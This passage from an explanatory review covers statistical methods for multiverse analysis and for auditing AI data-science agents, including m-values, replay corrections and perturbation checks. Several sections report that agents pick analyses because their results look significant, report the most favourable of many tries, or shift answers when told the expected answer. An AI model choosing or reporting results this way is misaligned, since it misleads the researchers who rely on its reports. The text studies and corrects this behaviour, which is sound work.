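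5. Find the share of shuffled data sets with a statistic at least as extreme as the real one. This share is the p-value.

They propose three statistics: the median estimate, the share of estimates with the more common sign, and the share that are significant with that sign. The table gives the results for the hurricane study and for two findings from an experiment with fictitious job applications. Applicants with distinctively Black names received fewer callbacks and seemed to benefit less from a better résumé.

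| Statistic | Hurricane names | Callbacks | Benefit of a better résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 1.63 more deaths (p = .459) | 3.1 points fewer (p < .002) | 2.0 points smaller (p = .030) |
| Estimates with the predicted sign | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = .156) | 90 of 90 (p = .125) | 79 of 90 (p = .13) |
| Predicted sign and significant | 37 of 1,728 (p = .850) | 85 of 90 (p < .002) | 13 of 90 (p = .162) |

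For the hurricanes, 425 of the 500 shuffled data sets had at least 37 significant results, which gives the p-value of .85. Nearly 99% of the real estimates had the predicted sign, but this adds little support because overlapping specifications tend to fall on the same side of zero even when no effect exists. The shuffled data often matched that share. Even the strongest possible result on the sign statistic can be weak evidence. All 90 callback estimates had the predicted sign, and the p-value was still .125.

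Shuffling is valid only if any hurricane could have had any name. This is doubtful here because all hurricanes before 1979 had names of the same gender.

When nobody assigned the variable at random, researchers can use a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing data. *Tone in politics is not systematically related to macro trends* sets out the procedure. For each specification *k*, the analyst subtracts the estimated effect *b̂*ₖ of the variable *x*ₖ from the outcome *y*ₖ:

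*y*ₖ* = *y*ₖ − *b̂*ₖ*x*ₖ

This creates an outcome with no effect. The analyst then draws rows at random, with replacement, and reruns all the specifications on them. Every specification must use the same rows, or the correlation between specifications would be lost.

A joint test can also be more reliable than the specifications it combines. *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) simulated five regressions that were unsuitable for the data. Each regression found a nonexistent effect more than 40% of the time, while the joint test found one about 5% of the time.

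*Post-Selection Inference in Multiverse Analysis (PIMA)* (Girardi, Vesely and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which the bootstrap gave too many false positives in most settings where the outcome was a count. The bootstrap also fails for yes-or-no outcomes in logistic regression, because the analyst has to subtract the effect on the log-odds scale, where "no" is minus infinity and "yes" is plus infinity. Subtracting a finite number leaves these values unchanged, so the effect stays in the data.

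### Two honest summaries of one grid

Take only the eight tutoring specifications in the earlier table. Their estimates are −0.65, −0.05, 0.60, 1.20, 2.35, 2.95, 3.60 and 4.20 points, and the last three are significant. Suppose an analyst shuffles which pupils received tutoring 1,000 times, with these invented results:

| Summary | Real data | Shuffles at least as extreme | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
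| Median estimate | 1.8 points | 38 | .038 |
| Positive and significant | 3 of 8 | 82 | .082 |

One analyst could honestly report a median gain of 1.8 points and a significant joint test. Another could just as honestly report no significant gain in most specifications and a non-significant joint test. The summaries differ partly because the estimate of 2.35 raises the median but counts as non-significant, just as the estimate of −0.65 does. Neither summary shows that the result depends on whether the analyst keeps the extreme scores.

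The same thing happened with real data in the résumé experiment. Testing for the smaller benefit of a better résumé gave p = .030 with the median and p = .162 with the count of significant results.

A median can also mix different estimands. *E-Values For Multiplicity Control In Multiverse Analysis* (Rognon-Vael and Rossell, 2026) gives the example of the pay gap between men and women, where a median of the gaps with and without adjustment for occupation describes neither the adjusted gap nor the unadjusted one.

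The right summary depends on what the multiverse is for, and *IPMAN* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about this. Some want a joint test, while others want to study individual specifications. In extreme bounds analysis, which the economist Edward Leamer proposed in 1983, the analyst reports the smallest and largest estimates. A relationship counts as robust only if it is significant in every model, so a single poor specification can disqualify it. That standard becomes harder to meet as the number of specifications grows, and one recent political science multiverse had 3.6 billion.

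### Which specifications can researchers name as significant?

A significant joint test doesn't show which specifications have an effect. Researchers could apply a Bonferroni correction to each one, but with 81 specifications this would require a p-value below about .0006, which is too strict when the results are highly correlated. Girardi and his co-authors developed post-selection inference in multiverse analysis (PIMA) to account for the correlation.

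PIMA begins with a test for a single regression. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether *x* is related to *y* after adjusting for some control variables. For each person *i*, the researcher uses the controls to predict both *x* and *y*, and multiplies the two prediction errors:

ν*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x̂ᵢ*)(*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*) / σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the errors in *y*. The products are called score contributions, and their sum divided by √*n* is the score. If *x* and *y* are related, most of the large products have the same sign, and the score is far from zero. If they are unrelated, the products scatter around zero, and flipping their signs at random makes little difference. The researcher flips the signs many times to see what scores to expect if there is no effect.

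Girardi and colleagues illustrated this with two simulated data sets of 100 observations. One round of random flips changed the score from 199 to −12 in the data set with a real effect, and from −1 to 30 in the one with no effect.

In a multiverse, each person has a score contribution in every specification. PIMA flips the signs of all of one person's contributions together, which preserves the correlation between specifications. It then standardises the scores and combines them, for example by taking their mean or maximum, to get a global p-value. The mean is usually better at finding a modest effect in many specifications, and the maximum at finding a strong effect in a few.

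PIMA uses closed testing to identify which individual specifications are significant. With three specifications, A, B and C, a researcher can identify A as significant only after rejecting "no effect" for A alone, for A and B together, for A and C together, and for all three. The number of combinations doubles with each extra specification, but using the maximum score avoids having to test each combination separately. In the simplest version, the researcher compares each specification's real score with the largest score in each round of flips. A specification is significant if its real score is larger than that maximum in at least 95% of rounds.

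The chance of wrongly finding an effect in even one specification is then at most about 5%, provided the sample is large enough and the models are sound. This holds even if the researcher sees all the results before picking a favourite from those that passed. Statisticians call this strong control of the family-wise error rate. The joint test of a specification curve offers weak control, which limits false positives only when no specification has an effect.

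Girardi and colleagues applied the method to a survey of 2,268 Italians about their willingness to have a COVID-19 vaccine. They modelled each of four control variables in three ways, which gave 3⁴ = 81 specifications, and compared answers from before, during and after the 2020 lockdown.

| Comparison | Global p-value | Specifications with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| After and before | .0006 | 81 of 81 |
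| After and during | .0008 | 29 of 81 |
| During and before | .14 | 0 of 81 |

The first two global p-values are almost the same, but PIMA confirmed the difference between "after" and "during" in only 36% of specifications. The other 52 specifications may also contain a difference that the test could not detect.

PIMA corrects for choosing among specifications, but not for a bias they all share. When Girardi and his co-authors left two important control variables out of every model, the false-positive rate exceeded 30%. Adding weak specifications also makes real effects harder to detect.

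Rognon-Vael and Rossell accept a less strict guarantee so that they can study many outcomes at once. They limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. Their method uses e-values, which are never negative and average at most 1 when no effect exists. When there is no effect, an e-value therefore reaches 20 or more at most 5% of the time. The limit on the false discovery rate holds however the tests are correlated, but the method often needs a large sample to detect any effects.

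They used it to test different technologies separately, and found that internet and social media use was associated with depression, low self-esteem and problems with peers. This is consistent with the near-zero average that Bartoš and colleagues found for technology use overall, because particular technologies can have associations that don't show up in an average.

### When the observations come in groups

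PIMA assumes that observations are independent, but pupils at the same school tend to resemble one another, as do repeated answers from one person. Analysts often handle such clusters with mixed-effects models, which let the average outcome or the effect of a variable vary between clusters. The analyst has to decide what may vary, and a wrong decision can make the standard errors too small.

Vesely and Andreella (2026), in *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)*, avoid this decision. They fit a separate regression in each cluster and keep one number from it, such as the estimated effect. They then flip signs for whole clusters instead of individual observations.

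They tested the extension on simulated data with 100 specifications, between 20 and 40 clusters, and no effect. Ordinary mixed-effects models gave far too many false positives, even with a Holm correction for the number of specifications. The problem was worst with few clusters and when the variable of interest did not vary within them. PIMAX kept the false-positive rate at or below 5%, allowing for simulation error. It still needs a reasonable number of clusters and estimates from each that are not too unstable.

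Vesely and Andreella also used PIMAX to study disability among 5,325 older Italians. Age was significant in all 48 specifications before and after correction. Chronic illness was significant in a third of them before correction and in none afterwards. In one uncorrected result, illness appeared to protect against disability (p = .006).

The correction removed that implausible finding, but it doesn't show that chronic illness and disability are unrelated. Correcting for 408 tests across all the predictors makes a real association easy to miss.

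### Weighting specifications by plausibility

A plain median counts every specification equally, so it depends on how finely the author divides the options. Suppose the eight-specification tutoring grid had three cutoffs for dropping extreme scores instead of one, and all three gave the same estimates. The grid would then have 16 specifications, and the median would fall from 1.8 points to 0.6 without any new evidence about tutoring. By contrast, *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* describes a many-analysts study as a multiverse weighted by how often analysts make each choice.

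Bayesian model averaging lets the data influence the weights. *Which Text Matters* (2026) recommends it because a specification curve shows that conclusions vary but not which specifications the data support. The analyst gives each model *M*ₖ a prior probability and updates it according to how well the model predicted the data *y*:

*p*(*M*ₖ | *y*) ∝ *p*(*y* | *M*ₖ) × *p*(*M*ₖ)

The average weights each model's estimate by that model's updated probability. Suppose one tutoring model adjusts for prior grades and schools and estimates a gain of 3.60 points, while a simpler model estimates 4.20. If the analyst considers them equally plausible beforehand and the data are nine times as probable under the first, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the average is 3.66. If the analyst had instead considered the simpler model nine times as plausible, the weights would be equal and the average would be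 3.90.

The two models in this example use the same pupils and test scores. Their probabilities would not be comparable if the outcomes or samples differed, so model averaging can't directly settle whether to drop extreme scores. A model that predicts well can also have the wrong estimand, for example because it adjusts for homework.

The weights can also be overconfident. According to *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023), when none of the models is correct, nearly all the weight can go to one of them even if others predict about as well, and a new sample might favour a different one. Rognon-Vael and Rossell add that model averaging does not strictly limit false positives in finite samples.

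Experts could instead weight specifications by how plausible they find them, which works for any fork. But this restores much of the freedom that a multiverse is supposed to remove. In the eight-specification grid, the weighted average is 0.9 points if the specifications that drop extreme scores get 80% of the weight, and 2.7 points if the specifications that keep them get 80%. Weights are more credible if outsiders set them without seeing the results and the author also reports the equally weighted average.

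### What a significant result means

Two methods can both give p < .05 and support very different claims, because their null hypotheses differ.

| Method | Null hypothesis | Claim if the null hypothesis is rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Joint test of a specification curve, or PIMA's global test | The effect is zero in every specification | At least one specification has an effect |
| PIMA's test of one specification | The effect is zero in that specification | That specification has an effect |
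| Bartoš and colleagues' meta-analysis | The average effect is zero | The average effect is not zero |

None of these claims means that a finding is robust in most specifications. PIMA can come closer to showing this by giving a lower limit for the number of specifications with an effect. In the vaccine study, the limit was 81 of 81 when comparing "after" with "before", but only 29 of 81 when comparing "after" with "during". Even a limit above half doesn't establish robustness on its own, because the effects could have opposite signs.

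The m-value measures how unusual one reported result is among the defensible alternatives. Large audits often report the share of specifications that support a finding. This share describes the grid of specifications but is not a statistical test.

### What to fix before seeing the results

An analyst who chooses the summary or test after seeing the results makes another data-dependent choice. In the résumé experiment, an analyst could have reported either p = .030 or p = .162. The choice of test for individual specifications can matter even more, as it did in the audit by Gao and Xiao. An agent can try every combination in minutes and report the most favourable result.

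Vesely and Andreella say that researchers should fix the specifications, the method of combining them, the number of sign flips and the significance level before looking at any results. Researchers should also fix any weights and the definition of "robust" in advance.

For the tutoring study, a plan could list the 32 specifications, weight them equally, and summarise them by their median. It could specify 1,000 shuffles and a threshold of .05 for claiming any effect. The benefit would count as robust only if PIMA found an effect in at least 17 specifications and all of those estimates were positive. A significant median with only 10 confirmed specifications would therefore be evidence of an effect but not a robust finding.

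## How can one reported result be compared with the analyses left out?

Auditors can rerun AI agents to find out whether a reported result is unusual among the results of reasonable analyses, or whether the agent chose the analysis because its result looked good. Auditors don't need to list every specification for either check, but both take dozens to thousands of agent runs.

| Method | What changes between runs | What stays fixed | Question it answers |
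|---|---|---|---|
| m-value | The analysis | The data | How unusual is this result among defensible analyses of the same data? |
| Replay correction | The data | The agent and its prompt | How strong is the evidence after allowing for how the agent chose the analysis? |
| Perturbation checks | Details that shouldn't matter, and whether the data contain a signal | The agent and the question | Does the agent keep answering yes, and does it stop when there is nothing to find? |

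### The m-value

Miao and colleagues introduced the m-value, the probability that another defensible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. It is like a p-value, except that the analysis varies instead of the data.

Write *D* for the data, *A* for a complete analysis, *T*(*D*, *A*) for its result and *t*₀ for the reported result. The distribution Π gives the probability that an analyst would choose each analysis. With *A* drawn from Π,

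*m* = 2 × min{Pr[*T*(*D*, *A*) ≤ *t*₀], Pr[*T*(*D*, *A*) ≥ *t*₀]}

The formula doubles the smaller tail probability, as a two-sided p-value usually does. If all 32 specifications in the invented tutoring study are equally likely, a reported estimate of 4.20 points has an m-value of 2 × 1/32, or about .06, because only one specification gives an estimate that high. An estimate of 2.35 has an m-value of 2 × 16/32, or 1, because 16 specifications give estimates at least that high.

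If researchers picked analyses from Π at random, their m-values would spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 5% would fall below .05. A larger share below .05 suggests that researchers disproportionately report results from the edges of the distribution.

### Estimating it with the Agentic Bootstrap

Researchers seldom record the analyses they consider and drop, so Π is normally unknown. The Agentic Bootstrap estimates it from the logs of AI agents. For the question about immigration and support for welfare, it worked as follows:

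1. A language model wrote personas for researchers who favour or oppose immigration, and a neutral one.
2. Twenty agents per persona each fitted 100 specifications over ten rounds.
3. The system logged all of these specifications, about 6,000, including those the agents would not have reported.
4. Another model reviewed them for major errors, which left 4,392.
5. The results of those 4,392 became the reference distribution, and the position of a reported result in it gave the m-value.

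Sixty runs at $1.68 each cost about $100. The same distribution can serve for every result anyone reports on that question from those data.

Miao and his co-authors compared results by z-value, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. The middle 95% of the agents' z-values ran from −5.3 to 2.9, from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. In effect size, this range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than sampling did.

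They then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 of the human teams in the original immigration study. Of these, 13.5% were below .05, compared with the 5% that random choice would produce. Among statistically significant analyses, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. The agents' 16.7% is a fairer benchmark for the 40% than 5% is, because significant results tend to lie further from the middle.

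Miao and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with substantial selective reporting, but other explanations are possible. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried. The agents' analyses also had to pass a review, while the human ones only needed a usable z-value. Immigration varies only across about 107 combinations of country and year, so a team that treated some 150,000 respondents as independent could get an extreme z-value by mistake. With about 21 analyses per team, a few teams with unusual methods could account for much of the excess.

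### Why a low m-value doesn't make a result wrong

The m-value depends on who defines Π and, like a median, changes when they divide the options more finely. For example, if the tutoring grid includes three similar rules for dropping extreme scores instead of one, it grows from 32 specifications to 64, and the m-value of the 4.20 estimate falls from .06 to .03.

Personas can have the same effect. Gunsilius and colleagues, who developed the rival replay correction, point out that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could make strongly negative results look more typical. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the value depends on the personas, the prompts and the software that runs the agents. When they rebuilt the distribution with a different company's agent, 93% of the human analyses stayed on the same side of .05. This result is reassuring about the choice of model, but it doesn't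 test the effect of changing the personas or prompts.

The instruction to vary the choices in every round also widened the distribution, so the logs probably contain many analyses that no researcher would have chosen as the main analysis. A wider distribution makes a reported result look less extreme.

A rare analysis may also be the correct one. When Gao and Xiao had two models audit the same paper, only one adjusted for a trend that began before the treatment. A researcher who made that adjustment could look like an outlier among the other model's analyses because of doing better work. Conversely, a mistake that most agents make would get an unremarkable m-value. A low m-value is a good reason to ask why an analysis differs from the others, but answering that question requires examining the methods.

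### Correcting a p-value for the agent's choice

The replay correction depends only on how much the result influenced the agent's choice of which analysis to report, so it doesn't require a distribution of reasonable analyses.

Suppose an agent reports an analysis with p-value *u*. If no effect exists and the test is valid, that analysis gives a p-value of *u* or less in a share *u* of all data sets. But readers see the analysis only when the agent selects it, so the relevant probability is the one among data sets where that happens. Bayes' rule gives

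Pr(p-value ≤ *u* | selected) = *u* × Pr(selected | p-value ≤ *u*) / Pr(selected)

The fraction on the right is the selection multiplier, λ. It compares how often the agent selects the analysis when it looks at least this favourable with how often the agent selects it overall. Therefore,

corrected p = *p* × λ

If the agent's choice of analysis doesn't depend on the result, λ is 1 and the p-value stays the same. If the agent is three times as likely as usual to select the analysis when its result looks this good, λ is 3 and the p-value triples.

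Gunsilius and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that chooses between two analyses and selects one of them with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is that analysis's own p-value. With no effect, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the agent selects the analysis half the time overall. In data sets where *p* is at most *u*, it averages *u*/2, and the agent selects the analysis with probability 1 − *u*/2. This gives

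λ = (1 − *u*/2) / (1/2) = 2 − *u*

corrected p = *u*(2 − *u*) = 2*u* − *u*²

For *u* = .05, the corrected value is .0975, so a nominal 5% test gives a false positive 9.75% of the time when the agent reports this analysis. Testing the corrected value against .05 brings the rate back to 5%. The original p-value must then be about .025 or lower to count as significant.

Gelman and Loken's example with men and women gave the same 9.75% for the same reason. An agent that always reports the smaller of two independent p-values will report an analysis with p-value *p* whenever the other p-value is larger, which has probability 1 − *p*.

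### Replaying the agent

Nobody knows a real agent's selection rule, but an auditor can estimate λ by resetting the agent and letting it choose again:

1. Save the program that the agent wrote for its reported analysis.
2. Draw random subsamples of the data, run the program on each, and sort them by whether the p-value is at least as low as the original.
3. Give a fresh copy of the agent the original prompt and one subsample, and repeat this for subsamples in both groups.
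4. Ask each copy to state the statistical model and null hypothesis it chose, and then whether they match the original.

If *a*₁ is the share of matches in the favourable group and *a*₀ the share in the other group,

corrected p = *u* *a*₁ / (*u* *a*₁ + (1 − *u*) *a*₀)

In the immigration study, GPT-6-Luna's match rates of 15.8% and 6.4% gave a λ of 2.42. The correction raised its p-value from .012 to .030, still below .05. In the minimum wage study, the correction raised GPT-6.1-Sol's p-value from .027 to .053, just above .05. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had shown no selection in that study, and its p-value stayed at .041.

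Subsampling takes each row at most once, whereas an ordinary bootstrap repeats rows. Real data sets don't normally contain duplicate rows, so an agent might react to them. Agents in early trials noticed when the sample size no longer matched the documentation, so Gunsilius and colleagues updated the documentation to match. If rows come in groups, the auditor has to draw whole groups, such as 16 of the 46 countries in the immigration data.

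Each subsample should also be a small share of the data. The original data set isn't a typical one, because something about it led the agent to this analysis, and large subsamples would retain that feature. If *f* is the share of the data in each subsample and ρ the probability that the agent selects the analysis, this can distort the selection probability by at most

√(*f*/2 × ln(1/ρ))

If the agent selects an analysis 10% of the time, the limit is 0.34 when subsamples contain a tenth of the data and 0.63 when they contain 35%, as in the immigration study. The actual distortion may be far smaller, but these limits are too loose to guarantee much at realistic sample sizes, so the case for the method rests largely on simulations.

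### How well the correction works

Gunsilius and colleagues tested the correction in cases with no real effect. One test used a known rule that picked the smallest of six p-values 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. The others used GPT-6-Luna on the simulated employment trials and on data from three real experiments with a treatment that had no effect.

| Test | Replays per result | False positives before correction | False positives after correction |
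|---|---|---|---|
| Known rule | 200 | 22% (expected) | 4.2% |
| Simulated employment trials | 640 | 98% | 5.1% |
| Three real experiments | 240 | 97% | 5.9% |

Because the number of replays was limited, a result counted as significant only if the upper confidence limit of its corrected p-value was below .05.

The agent also received a menu of 108 regressions and instructions for choosing which one to report. When it had to report the same regression every time, the correction left the p-value at .026. In another version, the agent could report that regression only if the estimate was negative and significant, and otherwise had to pick the most negative alternative. The correction raised that p-value to .366, close to the exact answer of .350.

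The correction also misses some real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test was significant in 49.5% of trials, while a test chosen in advance was significant in 78.8%. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 87.9% and 99.0%. A researcher who already knows which outcome matters should therefore choose the analysis in advance.

Estimates of λ are least precise when selection is strongest. In the simulated trials without an effect, the agent returned to its original analysis in only 0.3% of unfavourable subsamples. For 19 of the 99 results, none of the 640 replays matched, so λ could not be estimated and the method treated those results as non-significant.

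Replays account for nearly all of the cost. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as to run its program. The immigration result required 1,000 replays and the minimum wage result about 3,000. At $1.68 each, the cost of a run in the Agentic Bootstrap, 240 replays would cost about $400 and 3,000 about $5,000, although a replay might be cheaper if it doesn't have to fit 100 specifications. Every new result needs its own replays, whereas one reference distribution can provide m-values for many results.

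### What the correction assumes

The agent's selection has to be stable, meaning that λ must not be larger in the full data than in the subsamples. This can fail when a signal is visible only in a large sample. An effect with a z-value of 3 in the full data would have one of only about 0.95 in a tenth of it. If the effect led the agent to choose a different analysis in the full data, the replays may not show that change, and running more of them won't help.

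The agent also has to return to its original analysis reasonably often. A prompt such as "find me something interesting" may lead to a different analysis nearly every time.

Each copy must describe its own analysis truthfully and compare it correctly with the original. This is less demanding than an honest account of its motives, because the replays measure what the copy chose and don't rely on its explanation. A wrong description could still create a false match or hide a real one. For the minimum wage study, Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6.1-Sol judge the matches made by the weaker Luna.

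The correction adjusts only for selection. If an agent always chooses the same badly confounded regression, λ is 1 and the misleading p-value doesn't change. The correction also requires the prompt to be independent of the data. If a researcher reads the first results and asks the agent to try something else, the researcher becomes part of the selection process, and that part can't be reset and rerun.

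### When the two methods disagree

An m-value and a replay correction can give opposite impressions of the same result. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an m-value for GPT-6-Luna's immigration finding from 811 analyses in 60 runs of the same model. About 12% had a z-value at or below the reported −2.63, which gave an m-value of .23. The finding was therefore unremarkable among the available analyses, but the replays showed that the agent favoured it when it was significant.

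A negative estimate was typical, but the agent had still picked the clearest one. If a researcher commits in advance to an unusual method, the m-value may be very low even though no selection took place.

### Perturbation checks

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) propose two checks to help a user decide whether to believe an agent that answers yes. They gave GPT-5.2-Codex 11 data sets from a public benchmark, each with a yes-or-no question, and asked for a score from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes).

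The researchers changed each task in five ways that should not affect the answer: adding irrelevant columns, replacing the column names with generic labels, shuffling the column names, telling the agent the answer was yes, and telling it the answer was no. They ran each version 20 times, which gave 100 scores per data set. They then collected another 100 scores after shuffling the values in every column, which removes any relationship between the columns.

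The Yes check asks whether the average score on the real data is significantly above 50. The Overlap check compares the distributions of scores on the real and shuffled data, *f*ᵣ and *f*ₛ:

overlap = ∫ min(*f*ᵣ(*x*), *f*ₛ(*x*)) d*x*

An overlap of 0 means the two distributions are completely separate, and 1 means they are identical. Rewolinski and colleagues required a value below 0.2.

| Result | Data sets | Example |
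|---|---|---|
| Passed both checks | 5 | Skin tone and red cards |
| Passed only the Yes check | 1 | Student-teacher ratios in schools |
| Failed both checks | 5 | Hurricane names and deaths |

A yes was therefore not well supported in 6 of the 11 data sets, although a user who ran the agent only once could have got a yes on any of them. The agent was not necessarily wrong on all six, because its average answer was no in five of them. The danger in those five was relying on one unrepresentative run.

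The schools data show why the Overlap check is useful. Their average score was 55.8, slightly higher than the 53.5 for a mortgage lending data set that passed both checks. But the overlap was 0.28 for schools and 0.10 for mortgages, so the agent's answers about schools looked more like its answers to noise. The cutoff is a choice, and the schools data would have passed with a cutoff of 0.3.

Passing both checks doesn't show that an effect is large or causal. When Rewolinski and colleagues compared the real data with data containing a weak signal rather than no signal, the red-card and mortgage data sets no longer passed. A confounded association could also pass, because it is stable and disappears when the columns are shuffled. Shuffling every column separately also removes ordinary relationships, such as the one between age and experience, so an agent might respond partly to how artificial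 the data look.

Most data sets reached a stable classification within five runs on the real data, but the three most ambiguous ones needed far more. Asking an agent how certain the result is would take less computation, but it worked poorly. A supervising agent read each analysis and predicted how many of 100 reruns would give a more positive answer. Its predictions correlated only weakly with the actual number on real data (0.34) and even less on shuffled data (0.18), where a warning would have been most useful.

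## What does a multiverse cost when each specification is an ordinary regression?

With a paper's original data and code, AI agents can run a multiverse of roughly 100 to 250 regressions for less than $100. The regressions take little compute, and most of the remaining effort goes into getting the data, rebuilding the original analysis and deciding which alternatives are sound. Even a large multiverse covers only a tiny fraction of the possible specifications.

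### An agentic multiverse, step by step

In the 150-agent experiment by Gao and Xiao, most agents rediscovered forks that others had already found. Their agentic multiverse analysis avoids this waste by having one agent list the forks while others check the list and run the analyses. Eight agents work in sequence on a published paper:

1. A drafting agent records the paper's main claim and the published estimates behind it. A person reviews this record before the run continues.
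2. A reproduction agent recalculates those estimates from the authors' data. If a result is more than 15% off, the run stops.
3. A listing agent writes down every fork it can find, including options it suspects are wrong.
4. A rating agent grades every option, including the authors' own, by the same standard. It then selects the grid and the significance test.
5. A coding agent writes and runs a script that estimates every specification. If one can't run, the script must record an error and not substitute something similar.
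6. A reviewing agent checks the script and recalculates three random specifications. If it finds an error that makes the results untrustworthy, the script goes back for repair.
7. A commentary agent picks out the forks that most threaten the claim, looks up what the authors wrote about them and reruns any robustness checks they described.
8. A reporting agent produces the report with a script that calculates every number from the results.

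The rating agent has to choose the significance test before anyone estimates an alternative. Otherwise it could look at the estimates first and pick a test that gives a preferred result.

Across ten papers, the reviewing agents found five errors that made results untrustworthy and 41 that affected some specifications or their interpretation. For example, two coding agents made mistakes that would have produced plausible numbers. One labelled an invalid shuffling procedure a randomisation test. The other built a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none should exist, that allowed the real effect to influence the result.

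A correction can also change a conclusion. One paper studied a policy that began on a single date, so the agents tested its specification curve by pretending that the policy had begun on 172 other dates, and got a joint p-value of .09. But most of the analyses around nearby false dates also contained the true date, and moving the false dates further away lowered the p-value to .035. The correction was sensible, but readers need both figures, because a reviewing agent could favor corrections that help the claim.

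### Ten papers with data and code

Gao and Xiao tried the pipeline on ten papers from a leading management journal that shares its authors' data and code. The agents reproduced every main estimate almost exactly, then ran 1,755 alternatives.

In most of the papers, some units received a treatment, such as a new policy, and others served as controls. The table lists the two main results of papers D and F separately. "Clustering" means adjusting standard errors for similarity between observations from the same group, such as a region.

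| Paper | Specifications | Kept the published sign | Kept the sign with p < .05 | What the result depended on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% | Whether any test works with so few treated units |
| F, main analysis | 96 | 100% | 67% | Form of the treatment variable |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | Whether to compare units with themselves or with others |
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | Definition of the outcome |
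| F, secondary analysis | 74 | 68% | 20% | Form of the treatment variable |
| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | Cleaning of the sample, and the significance test |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | Adjustment for an earlier trend |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | Level of clustering |
| D, second outcome | 96 | 40% | 7% | Selection of the sample |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | Level of clustering |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | Whether units already treated can serve as controls |
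| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | Significance test |

Gao and Xiao describe support for the claims as ranging from zero to unanimous, but the unanimous support was only for the sign of the estimate. No claim was significant in more than 78% of its specifications.

In three papers, the rating agent rejected a choice behind the headline result. Paper A adjusted for variables measured after the policy began, two of which jumped at the start date. Without the adjustment, the typical estimate was about half the published one, though still positive. Paper C clustered its standard errors at a finer level than the areas to which the treatment applied. Clustering by area raised the p-value from below .001 to .150, even though the typical estimate in the grid was slightly larger than the published one. Paper D drew conclusions from a subsample that depended on a choice made after treatment. That subsample contained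 hardly any treated observations from the period after the change.

Paper J shows why the share of significant results is not enough on its own. Its share was 47%, but 90 of the 91 supporting specifications also showed an "effect" before the treatment had happened, so their estimates probably don't reflect the treatment.

These rates don't describe the journal as a whole, because Gao and Xiao drew only five of the papers at random. They picked three others while building the system and two for their topic.

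### 324 finance papers, mostly without data or code

Gao and Xiao's larger test, *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, covers 324 papers that use 13 natural experiments, which are events or rule changes that affect some firms or investors and not others. In one of them, American states adopted laws against hostile takeovers at different times. The agents found the authors' data or code for only 20 papers, and for nearly all the others they had to rebuild the data from commercial and public databases.

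Of the 324 main claims, 306 were directional, meaning the paper reported a positive or a negative effect. The study counts a directional estimate as reproduced if the agents' version has the published sign, a p-value of at most .10 and roughly the published size (usually within 25%). By this standard, the agents reproduced 42% of the estimates.

The main measure of robustness is the "share supported":

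share supported = specifications with the published sign and p < .10 / all specifications estimated

Specifications that change what the estimate measures don't count. If 48 of a paper's 192 specifications meet both conditions, its share supported is 25%. The average across papers was also 25%, and the median was 15%. For 23% of claims, no specification met both conditions. The sign was more stable, and on average 68% of specifications kept it. The agents estimated 62,409 specifications.

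If an effect doesn't exist, about half of the specifications should have the published sign by chance, and about 5% should have that sign and p < .10. The published claims did better than that, and better than the 16 papers that had reported no effect, where an average of 7% of specifications had the original sign and p < .10. But the comparison with chance is too generous to the published claims, because the agents used much of the same data as the original papers and would often have repeated a lucky result.

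The 25% also depends on the significance threshold, and would be 11% at p < .01. A low share of significant results doesn't make a claim false, since a real effect can lose significance when an analysis option adds noise.

### Did the agents reject too many of the authors' choices?

In 259 of the 324 papers, the grid left out at least one of the authors' own options because the rating agent either judged it invalid or fixed that fork at another option. A claim might look fragile only because the agent disagreed with the authors.

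To check this, the agents ran companion grids that restored the authors' options but not their significance test. Across the 251 directional claims with a companion grid, the average share supported rose only from 23% to 26%. It was 28% in the specifications that used the authors' option for every restored fork. The rejected choices therefore explain little of the low average, although they could matter a great deal for a single paper. The authors' significance test may matter more.

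### Substitute data and agent errors

Problems with the rebuilt data are harder to rule out. The agents reproduced 83% of the estimates when they had found the original data or code, but only 39% when they had not. Among the failures where they could compare sample sizes, theirs differed from the published size by more than 1% in 87% of cases. The share supported averaged 41% for reproduced claims and 14% for the rest. Some of the claims in the second group may be fragile, and for others the agents may have analysed the wrong sample, but we can't distinguish these cases from the 14% average alone.

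For 77 papers, the agents lacked at least one of the original data sources and used a substitute. They reproduced 33% of the directional estimates in this group, compared with 45% when they had all the original sources. But the average share supported was almost the same (24% and 25%), so substitute data can't be the main reason for the low overall figure.

In 49 papers, the first review found mistakes by the agents that were serious enough to make the estimates unreliable. The agents fixed all of these, but 108 lesser problems remained at the end in 69 papers, 14 of which could change estimates. In 115 papers, the rebuilt sample still had gaps that the reviewers thought were fixable.

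### Why a full multiverse is never full

The median finance paper had 26 choices with 215 options between them. The number of combinations depends on how the options are distributed. It is smallest if 25 choices have two options each and the last has the other 165:

2²⁵ × 165 ≈ 5.5 billion

It is largest if the options are spread as evenly as possible, with eight options for 19 of the choices and nine for the other seven:

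8¹⁹ × 9⁷ ≈ 7 × 10²³

A computing cluster that ran 10,000 regressions a second would take more than six days to finish the smaller set and about two trillion years to finish the larger one. Removing bad options doesn't solve the problem. The agents rated 21% of options invalid, and without them a paper like this would still have at least 4 billion combinations, provided every choice kept two options. (Some combinations would contradict or duplicate one another.)

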